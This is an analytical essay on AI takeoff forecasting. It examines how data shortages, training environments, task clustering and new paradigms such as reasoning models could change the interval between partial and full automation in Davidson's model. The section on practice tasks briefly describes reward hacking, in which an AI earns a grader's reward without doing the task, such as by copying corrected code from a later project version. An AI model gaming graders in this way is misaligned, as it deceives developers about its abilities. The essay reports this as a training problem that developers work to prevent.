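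The second adjustment is hard to make because, once new tasks count, the requirement for AGI depends on when AGI arrives, which is what the model is supposed to calculate. The critic compares this with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one set of conditions may fail when the conditions change. The critic concludes that anyone who expects important new tasks should put the model aside instead of reinterpreting its inputs. That conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. New kinds of work have little time to appear in a takeoff of a year or two, so they hardly change its length, and the 2020 task list is a reasonable stand-in. They would lengthen a takeoff of fifteen years, which gives them plenty of time to appear. They don't affect the interval as Davidson defines it, since he counts only the work of 2020.

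### Clusters and tails

Tasks might also be much more bunched than the model's smooth curve implies. In a toy example from Davidson, all work consists of 100 small tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and AI learns them one at a time in random order. If an employer can't use AI on part of a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks, there is almost no automation until AI has learned nearly all 100, and then AI takes over every job at about the same time. The interval is short because automation starts later but finishes at the same time.

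Bunching does not always have this effect, because the interval always begins when AI can do 20% of tasks. Suppose some tasks need 1e30 effective FLOP and the rest need about 1e36. If the easy tasks are 15% of the total, AI reaches 20% only when it can do the harder ones, and the interval lasts months. If they are 25%, AI passes 20% at 1e30, and effective compute must then grow by 6 OOMs, which takes 12 years at 0.5 OOMs a year. Two forecasters who disagree only about whether the easy share is 15% or 25% would therefore predict a fast and a slow takeoff, respectively.

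A long tail of hard tasks is simpler, because it delays only the date of full automation. In the critic's first story, 3 extra OOMs at the top added 3.6 years on Davidson's curve and 6 years on the rewritten one, or 1.2 to 2 years per OOM. The delay would be larger if the hardest tasks included parts of AI research, because AI could then do less to speed up its own development. It would be smaller if AI research were among the easier tasks, because automated research would then speed up progress through the tail. The reviewer thinks this is possible because code is easy to check and progress is easy to score.

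## Data and training environments as a separate limit

In the Full Takeoff Model, a company that doubles its computing power doubles its effective compute, even if it has nothing new to train on. But many tasks seem to require data or feedback that chips can't supply. To learn to prepare a firm's accounts, for example, an AI needs records of people doing the work well, corrections from accountants, or a training environment, which is a simulated or real setting where it can attempt the task repeatedly and be scored. People have to produce these, and having more chips does little to speed up their work.

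Davidson's Open Philanthropy report leaves open whether accounting for data, which his model omits, would make takeoff slower or faster. Rising investment and automation would raise the supply of data, as they raise the supply of chips and algorithms in his model. But when he wrote, effective compute was already growing fast, whereas the amount of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years.

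### How a shortage slows the crossing

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, so crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8 years. Suppose also that the data a developer needs grows as the square root of effective compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times the data. This second assumption has some basis in pre-training, where computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text. If a developer increases both by the same factor, each grows as the square root of the compute.

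On these assumptions, data needs rise by 0.25 OOMs a year. If usable data grows by only 0.1 OOMs a year, or about 26%, it can support compute growth of 0.2 OOMs a year, and the crossing takes 20 years. If sample efficiency, the amount a system learns from each example, also improves by 0.15 OOMs a year, the two gains add up to the required 0.25 and the crossing takes 8 years again.

pace = the smaller of 0.5 and 2 × (growth in data + growth in sample efficiency)

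| Assumption | Pace (OOMs a year) | Years to cross 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Data never runs short | 0.5 | 8 |
| Usable data grows 0.1 OOMs a year | 0.2 | 20 |
| As above, and sample efficiency grows 0.15 OOMs a year | 0.5 | 8 |
| Data grows 0.1 OOMs a year, but developers start with 0.5 OOMs to spare | 0.5, then 0.2 | 15 |
| Data grows 0.1 OOMs a year, but extra compute makes up half the shortfall in pace | 0.35 | 11 |

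The fourth row allows for a stock of data that developers have not yet used. This stock lasts a little over three years, and the data shortage slows them down only after that. The last row is a simple version of Davidson's joint gap, in which compute can partly replace data. A developer can replace data with compute by letting a model work on a problem for longer than usual, checking its answers and training the next model on the best ones.

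People disagree about how far this replacement can go. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of the money. If they are right, the 20-year row is closer to the truth than the 11-year row. They run Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they gain if developers believe them.

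The example treats sample efficiency as separate from software progress, though the two overlap. If Davidson's assumed 0.14 OOMs a year of software progress also reduced the data needed by the same factor, the crossing would take a little over 8 years, and the data objection would almost disappear. However, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a defence of rapid takeoff, concedes that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If so, the 0.5 OOMs a year already depends on a steady supply of better data, and a shortage would slow the growth of effective compute itself.

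### Web text since 2023

The first version of the objection concerned text. The 2023 review report that argued for extending Davidson's median timelines began with data, which its author expected to get worse as well as scarcer. As people publish more AI-written text, later models learn from it and pick up its errors. The author compared this to photographing a photograph, then photographing the result. Hiring people to write new text might not help, since one study estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to do their tasks.

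The rest of the argument was legal and political. Courts might forbid companies to use text they had gathered without permission. Publishers might withdraw their content, and powerful professional bodies, especially in American medicine, might keep their members' work out of training. The author thought these threats could delay timelines by years. Davidson agreed with the general direction of the argument, but replied that synthetic (AI-generated) data might eventually be better than random internet text.

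About 79% of large news sites now block the programs that AI companies use to collect text, following disputes over copyright and payment, according to *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. But companies can also buy access. News Corp has announced licensing deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit receives about $60 million a year for its discussions. Exame also cites industry reports that data accounts for up to 30% of the cost of training some advanced models. This evidence suggests the copyright disputes have made good text more expensive, but the largest developers can still get it.

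The fear that AI-generated text would pollute training data has also proved partly right. Exame describes work by Oxford researchers on model collapse, in which models that learn mainly from the output of other models gradually get worse. How developers produce the synthetic data matters a great deal, though. The team behind BeyondWeb, a method for generating synthetic data, reports on the blog of the investment firm Radical Ventures that using a language model to extend web documents gains little over repeating the documents. The team's more carefully designed data did better than plain rephrasing. The team has an interest in the second finding, but the first is a limit on its own field.

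Forethought judges that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is one author's reading, not a measurement. A shortage of general text affects nearly everything a language model learns, so it should delay partial and full automation by similar amounts. By contrast, if healthcare, which is about 18% of the American economy, shut AI out, AI could still reach the 20% milestone but not 100%.

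### Practice tasks with reliable scores

AI developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that reinforcement learning makes up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Six months earlier it was probably less than a quarter.

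The data objection now concerns the supply of these practice tasks. If skills learned in one environment carried over to most others, developers would need relatively few tasks. Scale's head of product for agents told Kantrowitz that skills carry over to some extent, but that there are "fundamental limitations". On that view, each kind of work needs its own tasks, and developers will have to choose which kinds to build tasks for first.

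For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that supply them. A typical task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program that checks the result. For example, the AI might have to fix a bug so that the software passes its tests, or make a summary table in a copy of Excel. The task has to be hard but possible, because if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones for training. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

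Tasks become less useful for training as AI improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The settings in which the tasks take place stay useful for longer. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, a replica of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. Barber and Denain heard a figure of around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack. So developers can accumulate settings but must keep producing harder tasks to use in them.

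Reliable scoring is the hardest part. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which an AI earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by finding the corrected code in a later version of the same project. Removing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said that only the difficulty of producing enough good tasks limited the company's revenue.

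Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and in rare cases $20,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Erdil and colleagues estimate that training on one task uses $2,400 of compute, assuming 64 attempts per training run and five runs. In August 2025, xAI charged $15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for Grok 4's output. Erdil and colleagues expected that within a year one attempt would use about 500,000 tokens, which costs $7.50 at that price. A developer's own cost may be lower, since the retail price includes any margin xAI earns. At face value, the estimate means that training on Anthropic's hypothetical tasks would take another $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute.

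Developers spend much less on tasks than on compute as a whole. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year alone. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, which covers much more than environments. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that human data costs more than compute, but that comparison covers only post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model, and leaves out the compute for pre-training and experiments.

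The interviews suggest that budgets are small because developers can't buy more good tasks at any reasonable price, not because they already have all the tasks they want. Revenue figures look more encouraging. Scale AI expected its sales to rise from about $870 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025, which is growth of 0.36 OOMs a year, well above the 0.25 that the invented example requires. But spending can rise much faster than the number of tasks. Erdil and colleagues predicted that the sensible price of a task would rise about fivefold in a year. At that rate, a doubled budget would buy 60% fewer tasks, though presumably better ones. Nobody seems to have published a time series for the amount of usable data across all tasks, so the growth rate that matters most in the example remains a guess.

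### Work that leaves little to train on

Training environments for mathematics and coding came first, partly because the answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain found that demand is now growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Data for the tasks that come after these is harder to find, because much of what people know about their jobs is not written down, firms keep their records private, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and some work happens in factories.

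Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks the internet holds writing about the work rather than a record of the work itself. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is what a programmer makes. For example, players of the board game Dominion have published plenty of strategy advice, and Anthropic's Claude models can write well about the game, but Reed says Claude isn't great at playing it. He compares training on such writing to teaching AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go, from chess commentary instead of from games.

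Reed therefore doubts that better sample efficiency would help much. If a developer has no relevant data on which of several drone designs would most help an army, an AI that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing. The formula in the invented example leaves out this problem because it applies only when there is some data.

Reed also doesn't think developers can simulate what they lack. His first reason is that an AI company can't tell whether its system is improving at a job without seeing real results. He cites a finding on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This is a serious point because software has the most data and the best tests of any field, so graders for management or diplomacy would presumably be worse.

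Reed's second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when they choose what to buy, so no simulation can contain it beforehand. He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which is slow and expensive. He calls this argument more speculative than the first and warns readers that he makes bold claims, often flippantly.

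Hayek's point is more relevant to Reed's subject than to Davidson's interval. Reed wants to show that automated AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. Davidson's interval ends earlier, at the level of a human professional. Professionals can't know in advance what customers will want either. They learn a job by doing it for months or years, usually with a colleague to correct them. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would also need to learn on the job, though it might share what it learned among many copies. Reed doesn't estimate how long that learning would take.

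### Whether AI research can remove the limit

Forethought accepts that today's methods need far too much data to learn every job in the economy, but expects developers to automate AI research first and use it to find better methods. It expects a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the amount of computing hardware barely changes. One result would be a learning algorithm that needs no more examples of a task than a person does.

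The essay discusses whether a lack of data would stop the explosion before it could produce such an algorithm. It describes the amount of data as a minor problem, because better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. It describes two other problems as more serious.

The first is quality. Companies now improve their data by drawing on human skill, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to produce examples better than any that exist, which is harder. Forethought calls this point the human-quality ceiling. It doesn't expect data quality to stop improving there, since people can already set and check problems they could not solve themselves. Developers have also been getting closer to the ceiling in many fields, so if software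 progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably small.

Forethought calls the second problem the paradigm tax. AI that matches human researchers will have learned today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and pieces of code. When it invents a new method, it will have only its own few papers to learn from, and it may fall below human level until it has generated enough examples.

Forethought thinks both problems slow every step of progress without changing whether each step is faster than the last. In its example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck stretches these steps to 6 months and 1.5 months, progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

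This argument assumes that the handicap is about the same at each step, which the essay asserts with little evidence. The assumption can be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion. If two steps would have taken 4 months and 1 month, and the first takes 50% longer, progress still accelerates unless the second takes at least six times as long as planned. If the second step would have taken 3 months instead of 1, a doubling would be enough to stop the acceleration. Checking whether an example is good could well get harder the further AI moves beyond human ability, so the conclusion is safest for forecasters who already expected steep acceleration.

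The premise about the learning algorithm is weaker. Forethought estimates that current language models learn from 5 to 6 OOMs more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime. At the 0.15 OOMs a year in the invented example, closing that gap would take 33 to 40 years. Forethought therefore relies on a sharp break with the trend, and it admits that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved. It is unsure whether ordinary training can reach human level. It has more hope for in-context learning, where a model picks up a skill from material in its context without changing its parameters, but expects this to require models that reason in internal representations instead of words.

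Forethought also argues that a learning algorithm that AI developed on digital tasks would work on other jobs. A system that has learned chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it now handles images, sound and robot control. But in each case the algorithm had plenty of data in the new field. AlphaZero, for example, could play as many games against itself as it needed, under fixed rules. Neither example therefore shows that an algorithm that learns quickly in one field will learn quickly in another. Human beings are better evidence, since evolution shaped the brain for hunting and people now use it for physics, but they are a single case.

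Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Forethought reasonably answers that, for computer work, developers could build an algorithm on coding and mathematics and then test it on accounting software, online games and old government IT systems. If it learned all of those quickly, it would probably learn other office jobs too. The answer is less convincing for work whose results take years to appear, because neither the algorithm nor its developers would get quick feedback.

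In Forethought's scenario, the last step is collecting the data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of recorded experience per occupation. An AI would learn highly specific roles more slowly, by shadowing the one person who does the job. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

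Forethought sees the main obstacle at that stage as firms' possible refusal to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. An AI company could offer a firm more than it expects to earn, or train a private system that only that firm can use. But each firm may prefer to hold out. In Forethought's example, three firms earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third firm has the only scarce data left and takes $4 of that, leaving the two sellers worse off than before. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out.

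Refusals of this kind would mostly delay the use of AI rather than the dates that define Davidson's interval, because those dates depend on what firms could do within a year, whether or not they choose to. If gathering examples counts towards that year, four months of recording fits within it, and AI could readily automate many jobs before it had been trained on examples of people doing them. Jobs that take AI longer than a year to learn would not count as readily automatable.

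Forethought's reply also applies only once AI research has been automated. Forethought grants that data might significantly delay that automation, since there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers choose their experiments. If AI reaches the 20% milestone before it can match human researchers, that delay falls within the interval, and the later explosion can't make up for it.

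### Effects on the interval

If data is scarce only for the hardest tasks, the interval gets longer. In the invented example, suppose the shortage affects only the last of the 4 OOMs, which covers about 22% of tasks on Davidson's best-guess curve. AI crosses the first 3 OOMs in 6 years, but the last takes 5 years instead of 2, so the interval grows from 8 years to 11. This case is plausible because developers first built environments for work that is easy to score and have left the rest for later.

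A one-off shortage that affects all tasks, such as two years lost to legal disputes before the 20% milestone, delays both milestones but leaves the interval between them near 8 years. If usable data instead grows too slowly throughout the interval, the interval lengthens towards 20 years, even though the shortage is the same for easy and hard tasks.

A sample-efficient learner could make the interval shorter than it would have been with no data shortage. Suppose data held AI back before the 20% milestone while effective compute kept growing, so that AI gets there with 2 OOMs more effective compute than the milestone requires. If developers find the learner within four years of the milestone, AI can immediately use all the accumulated compute. Effective compute then needs to grow by only another 2 OOMs from its level at the milestone, so the interval is 4 years instead of 8, plus any time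 AI needs to learn individual jobs. If the learner takes six years to arrive, the interval is about 6 years.

This depends on developers continuing to buy chips while they lack the data to use them well. If Erdil and colleagues are right that chips and data are each of little use without the other, investors would probably have slowed their spending, and less compute would be available when the learner arrived.

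## New algorithmic paradigms

The fast learner that Forethought hopes for would be a new kind of algorithm, and in Davidson's model a new algorithm can only reduce the compute needed for training. Some critics think that certain ideas do more. They expect full automation to require a paradigm shift, meaning a new method that can do things the old methods could not do even with more compute. Such a shift could lengthen the interval by many years, leave it unchanged or cut it to almost nothing, depending mostly on which tasks need the new method and how much compute developers already have when they find it.

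### The ideas of 2020

Davidson isn't certain of his premise that enough compute would have produced AGI with the ideas of 2020. The largest estimate in Cotra's Bio Anchors is about 1e41 FLOP, roughly the computation that all animal brains performed during evolution. A developer with that much compute could in principle repeat the search that produced the human brain. Bio Anchors left a 10% chance that AGI would need more, and Davidson cut this to 4% in his Open Philanthropy report.

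The evolution argument makes the premise hard to deny in principle, but it gives little support to Davidson's best guess of 1e36 FLOP, which is 100,000 times less than 1e41. A blind search would not find AGI with 1e36 FLOP, so that much compute would be enough only if the algorithmic ideas of 2020 were good.

Davidson allows his imaginary experts two to five years of experiments, which is a long time in this field. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, became popular in 2022. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Neither idea contradicts the premise if the experts would have found both within five years, but both may contradict it if "2020 methods" means only larger copies of GPT-3. The first reading is closer to Davidson's wording, but it makes the premise less useful for forecasting,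 because nobody can say in advance which future ideas the experts would have found.

### Cheaper or newly possible

One can tell the two kinds of idea apart by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach a given level of ability. If the new method needs a tenth as much at every level, it is a pure multiplier, and Davidson's formula handles it correctly. If the old method can't reach some level with any amount of compute, the new method makes a new ability possible. Many real ideas fall in between, with a finite advantage that grows quickly as the level rises.

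Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, researchers who have long written about AI forecasting, commissioned a comparison of two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the results for two search budgets, measured in nodes (the positions a program examines).

| Search budget | Stockfish's lead in Elo (chess rating) points | Compute Stockfish needs to match Fritz |
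|---|---|---|
| 100,000 nodes | about 1,000 | 100 times less |
| 10 million nodes | about 800 | about 500 times less |

The last column gives the compute the new program saves when matching the old one's level, which is 2 to 3 OOMs. Davidson also made the reverse comparison and concluded that the old program would need more than 10 extra OOMs of compute to play as well as the new one. His model has compute requirements halving about every two years, or falling by about 3.5 OOMs over 23 years, which is close to the first figure and far below the second.

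In his list of open questions, Davidson admits that when an algorithm first achieves something new, it often uses orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have needed, which is "at odds with our formalism". He adds that a better account of software progress might imply that 1e36 FLOP would not have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. This is a large concession, since the model measures every task by the compute it would require using 2020 algorithms.

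The chess result also shows why an outsider can rarely tell the two kinds of idea apart. Fritz would play perfectly with unlimited search, so Stockfish did not make anything newly possible. But no one will ever give Fritz ten billion times (10 OOMs) more compute. At 0.5 OOMs a year, that increase would take 20 years, which is longer than most estimates of the whole interval. In practice, an idea that saves 10 OOMs is therefore as necessary as one that makes something newly possible. Forecasters should ask whether the old methods would reach full automation with the compute that developers will have during the interval.

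Experiments can partly settle whether a new idea multiplies effective compute or adds an ability that scaling alone would not. A developer can train a larger model with the old method and see whether it acquires the ability. If it does, the new idea was a multiplier. If it doesn't, the ability might appear after another tenfold increase or never, and no one can tell which without paying for the larger run. Researchers can also remove one idea from a modern system and measure the loss in performance, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models, but only the largest companies can afford to do this at full scale. Estimates of effective compute don't help, because they count any improvement as software progress, whatever its cause.

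### What the critics think is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized Bio Anchors in a December 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet no one would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought that machines use computation differently from brains, just as they use power differently. How much computation an AI needs, on his view, depends on what its designers know, which can't be inferred from the brain. He also noted that Moravec had used a comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict human-level AI in about 2010.

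Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from knowledge nobody yet had. If he is right, the compute AGI would need with 2020 methods is the wrong quantity to estimate, because no one will build it that way. This objection undermines the date in Bio Anchors more than the length of Davidson's interval. An unknown method could need much more or much less compute than Davidson assumes.

Davidson describes people at MIRI as expecting a transition within years from "shallow" systems, which don't help much with science, to "deep" ones that can do nearly all of it. He translates this into his own terms as a small effective FLOP gap. That roughly captures the length of the transition but leaves out the reason for it. In their view, the two kinds of system differ in how they think, so a developer could add compute to a shallow system for years without getting a deep one.

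The 2023 review report that recommended extending Davidson's timelines claimed, more narrowly, that language models of the 2020 kind could not abstract, or draw a general rule from particular cases and apply it to new ones. Without this ability, it argued, they could never reliably do safety-critical work, however much compute went into them, and would remain tools that make human workers more productive. The author expected a solution one day, perhaps after a pause of unknown length, and later put the field "a major breakthrough or two" away.

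Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for about a decade, believes language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sets out his alternative, a system that learns a model of how the world behaves, largely by observation, and uses it to predict the results of its actions and plan. He often points out that a small child takes in at least as much data through its eyes as the largest language models do from text.

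LeCun's argument is strongest for work that involves the physical world. For example, a model trained mainly on text may be poorly suited to a plumber's cognitive tasks. It is weaker for office work, where the inputs and outputs are mostly documents, code and messages. If world models are necessary only for the first kind of work, AI could reach the 20% milestone without them but would need them to reach 100%.

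Other researchers think the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that AGI was still about a decade away. One of the shortcomings he named was that a user can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. Continual learning overlaps with the sample-efficient learning that Forethought wants, but a system could learn quickly within one conversation and still forget what it learned when the conversation ends.

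None of these critics claims that current methods are useless for most work, which matters for the interval. Davidson gives a historical parallel in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 with methods that never reach 100%.

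### Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

Reasoning models are the best test so far. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models learn to produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They therefore use far more computation per question than earlier models.

Davidson anticipated part of this in 2023, when he noted that a developer can often improve an AI by letting it "think" for longer, for instance by having it write many answers and submit the best. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson concluded that longer thinking could cut the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more. In one example, a company trains a model with 1e34 FLOP, 100 times too little for AGI, and then uses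 enough computing power to run 100 billion copies of AGI. He supposes that it might get the output of 1 billion copies, in effect substituting 2 OOMs of running compute for 2 OOMs of training compute.

Adding this trade to the simulation makes AGI arrive about five years earlier under Davidson's best-guess settings. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, his reviewer considered the trade important enough that the model should always include it, and gave a theoretical argument that it works for at most about three orders of magnitude.

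Trading longer thinking for less training compute shortens the interval only if it helps more with the hardest tasks than with easier ones. If longer thinking lowers the training requirement for every task by 2 OOMs, the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation is still 4 OOMs, and crossing it at 0.5 OOMs a year still takes 8 years. If it lowers the requirement for full automation by 2 OOMs and the 20% requirement by only 1, the gap falls to 3 OOMs and crossing it takes 6 years. This second case is plausible for work like mathematics, where an AI can try many approaches and check each one, but less plausible for work in which nobody can recognise a good answer quickly.

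The same reviewer disagreed that the framework covered chain-of-thought reasoning. They called such reasoning "a qualitative advance" over models that only predict text, and likened the difference to that between a snap judgement and deliberate thought. They thought measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture this change. The reviewer compared the whole project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, and said they would not be shocked if some new trick led to full automation within a few years.

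Early results on ARC-AGI seemed to support the reviewer. François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, introduced this test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of o3, OpenAI's second reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much compute. Chollet, a sceptic about scaling, called this a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to that result.

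Other evidence suggests that he overstated the last point. In June 2024, before any reasoning model was available, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle. He kept the programs that reproduced the worked examples and used them to answer. This raised the score to 50% on a public set of puzzles, which is easier than the set used to test OpenAI's model. An old-style model therefore gained most of the missing ability from a lot of extra computation and a way of checking its answers, as one would expect from Davidson's trade between training and thinking. But Greenblatt also wrote careful instructions for the model, and the method works only when a program can test each guess.

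Reasoning models look like a multiplier on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and more like a new ability on tasks where blind sampling fails. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, written by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the remaining limitations of AI systems as of September 2025: poor performance on certain types of task, insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and little capacity for original insight. It attributes much of the progress on these to increases in the compute that developers use to train and run the systems, whereas the first version of Davidson's premise concerned training alone. UK AISI still thinks that AI needs further advances on all fronts before it can reliably automate most cognitive work.

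### The ARC-AGI tests since 2025

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0% on it, and the critics' case looked strong again. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player must explore to learn how each game works and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at release was about 0.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% on another harness, which uses tools OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% score is the one comparable with the March result.

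These results are strong evidence against the review report's claim about abstraction, since ARC stands for "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus". They are weaker evidence against its author's wider view, because the systems of 2026 aren't the 2020-era models the author described. If reasoning models were one of the "breakthrough or two", the author was right that the field needed something new, but wrong to expect the search for it to hold AI back for years. Yudkowsky's position is hard to test in this way, because he didn't say what the missing knowledge was.

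Critics can reasonably answer that the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the software around the model, so part of the measured ability comes from people who designed tools for this kind of task. They can also point out that ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet's standard is that AGI will have arrived when researchers can no longer make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so a high score on one test just prompts a harder one. But the tests have been lasting for less time. The first lasted about five years and the second 16 months, and AI went from almost nothing to 62.7% on the third in six months.

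In the 14 months between the two ARC-AGI-2 scores, AI went from failing nearly all the puzzles to solving nearly all of them. Even if effective compute had grown by 2 OOMs a year, it would have grown by only about 2.3 OOMs in that time. This suggests either that the puzzles are close together on Davidson's scale or that some new idea made them much easier at once. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and companies seldom publish enough about their training methods to settle the question.

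### When a breakthrough lengthens the interval

If the critics are right that something is still missing, an invented example shows how much this could change the interval. Suppose that effective compute alone would take 8 years to cross the gap, and that the missing idea has not been found by the 20% milestone. The idea has roughly a 10% chance of being found each year, so finding it takes ten years on average.

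If full automation needs both the compute and the idea, the interval ends when the later of the two arrives. There is a 45% chance that the idea takes longer than 8 years, and in those cases the average further wait is 10 years:

expected interval = 8 + 0.45 × 10 = 12.5 years

If instead the idea would be enough by itself, with whatever compute developers had at the time, the interval ends when the earlier of the two arrives. The two arrival times average 8 and 10 years, so their sum averages 18 years. Subtracting the later arrival's average of 12.5 years gives an expected interval of 5.5 years.

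The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Average rate of arrival | Compute and idea both needed | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 21.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 10% a year | 12.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 20% a year | 9.0 years | 4.0 years |

A necessary idea can add many years when discoveries are rare, but a sufficient one can save at most the 8 years that compute would have taken. If full automation required two ideas, one after the other, the expected interval at the 10% rate would be about 20.6 years.

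With one necessary idea at the 10% rate, the median interval is still 8 years, because the idea arrives in time in 55% of cases. However, the interval exceeds 23 years in one case in ten. Davidson's headline figure is a median, so an objection of this kind could be largely correct and hardly change it. The effect would appear in the upper percentiles, where his own estimates are well above those of the simulation.

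The expected interval also depends on when researchers started looking for the idea. If they started five years before the 20% milestone, the interval falls from 12.5 years to 10.7, because they may already have found the idea by then.

A breakthrough that AI needs before it can do even 20% of tasks has a different effect. If investors hold back until someone finds it, spending and compute start to climb later, both milestones slip by the same amount, and the interval between them stays at 8 years. But investors may keep buying chips in the meantime. Suppose developers already have enough compute for the 20% milestone and lack only the idea, which again arrives at the 10% rate. Each year of waiting then shortens the interval by a year, and the interval averages 2.5 years. In 45% of cases, developers have enough compute for full automation before the idea arrives, and AI goes from doing less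 than 20% of tasks to doing all of them almost at once.

A paradigm shift can also change the pace of progress. Programs took decades to go from human amateur level to the level of the best players in checkers, chess and Go. Davidson suggests that this progress may have been slower partly because machine learning improves faster than the older methods, which relied on hand-written rules. If a new method doubled the pace from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year halfway through an 8-year crossing, the crossing would take 6 years instead.

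### How likely a sudden jump is

Davidson allows for the most abrupt cases by giving a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. At 0.5 OOMs a year, ten years of progress is 5 OOMs, which is more than his best guess for the whole gap. He finds the specific arguments for a jump in AI unconvincing.

He puts the chance of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15% with no discontinuity, and about 25% overall. The difference of 10 percentage points is larger than 6, so he must also be allowing for smaller jumps or other causes. The frequency of jumps in past technologies is a reasonable starting point, but his heavy reduction of it is a judgement, and his own list of open questions includes how much algorithmic progress has come in unusually large steps.

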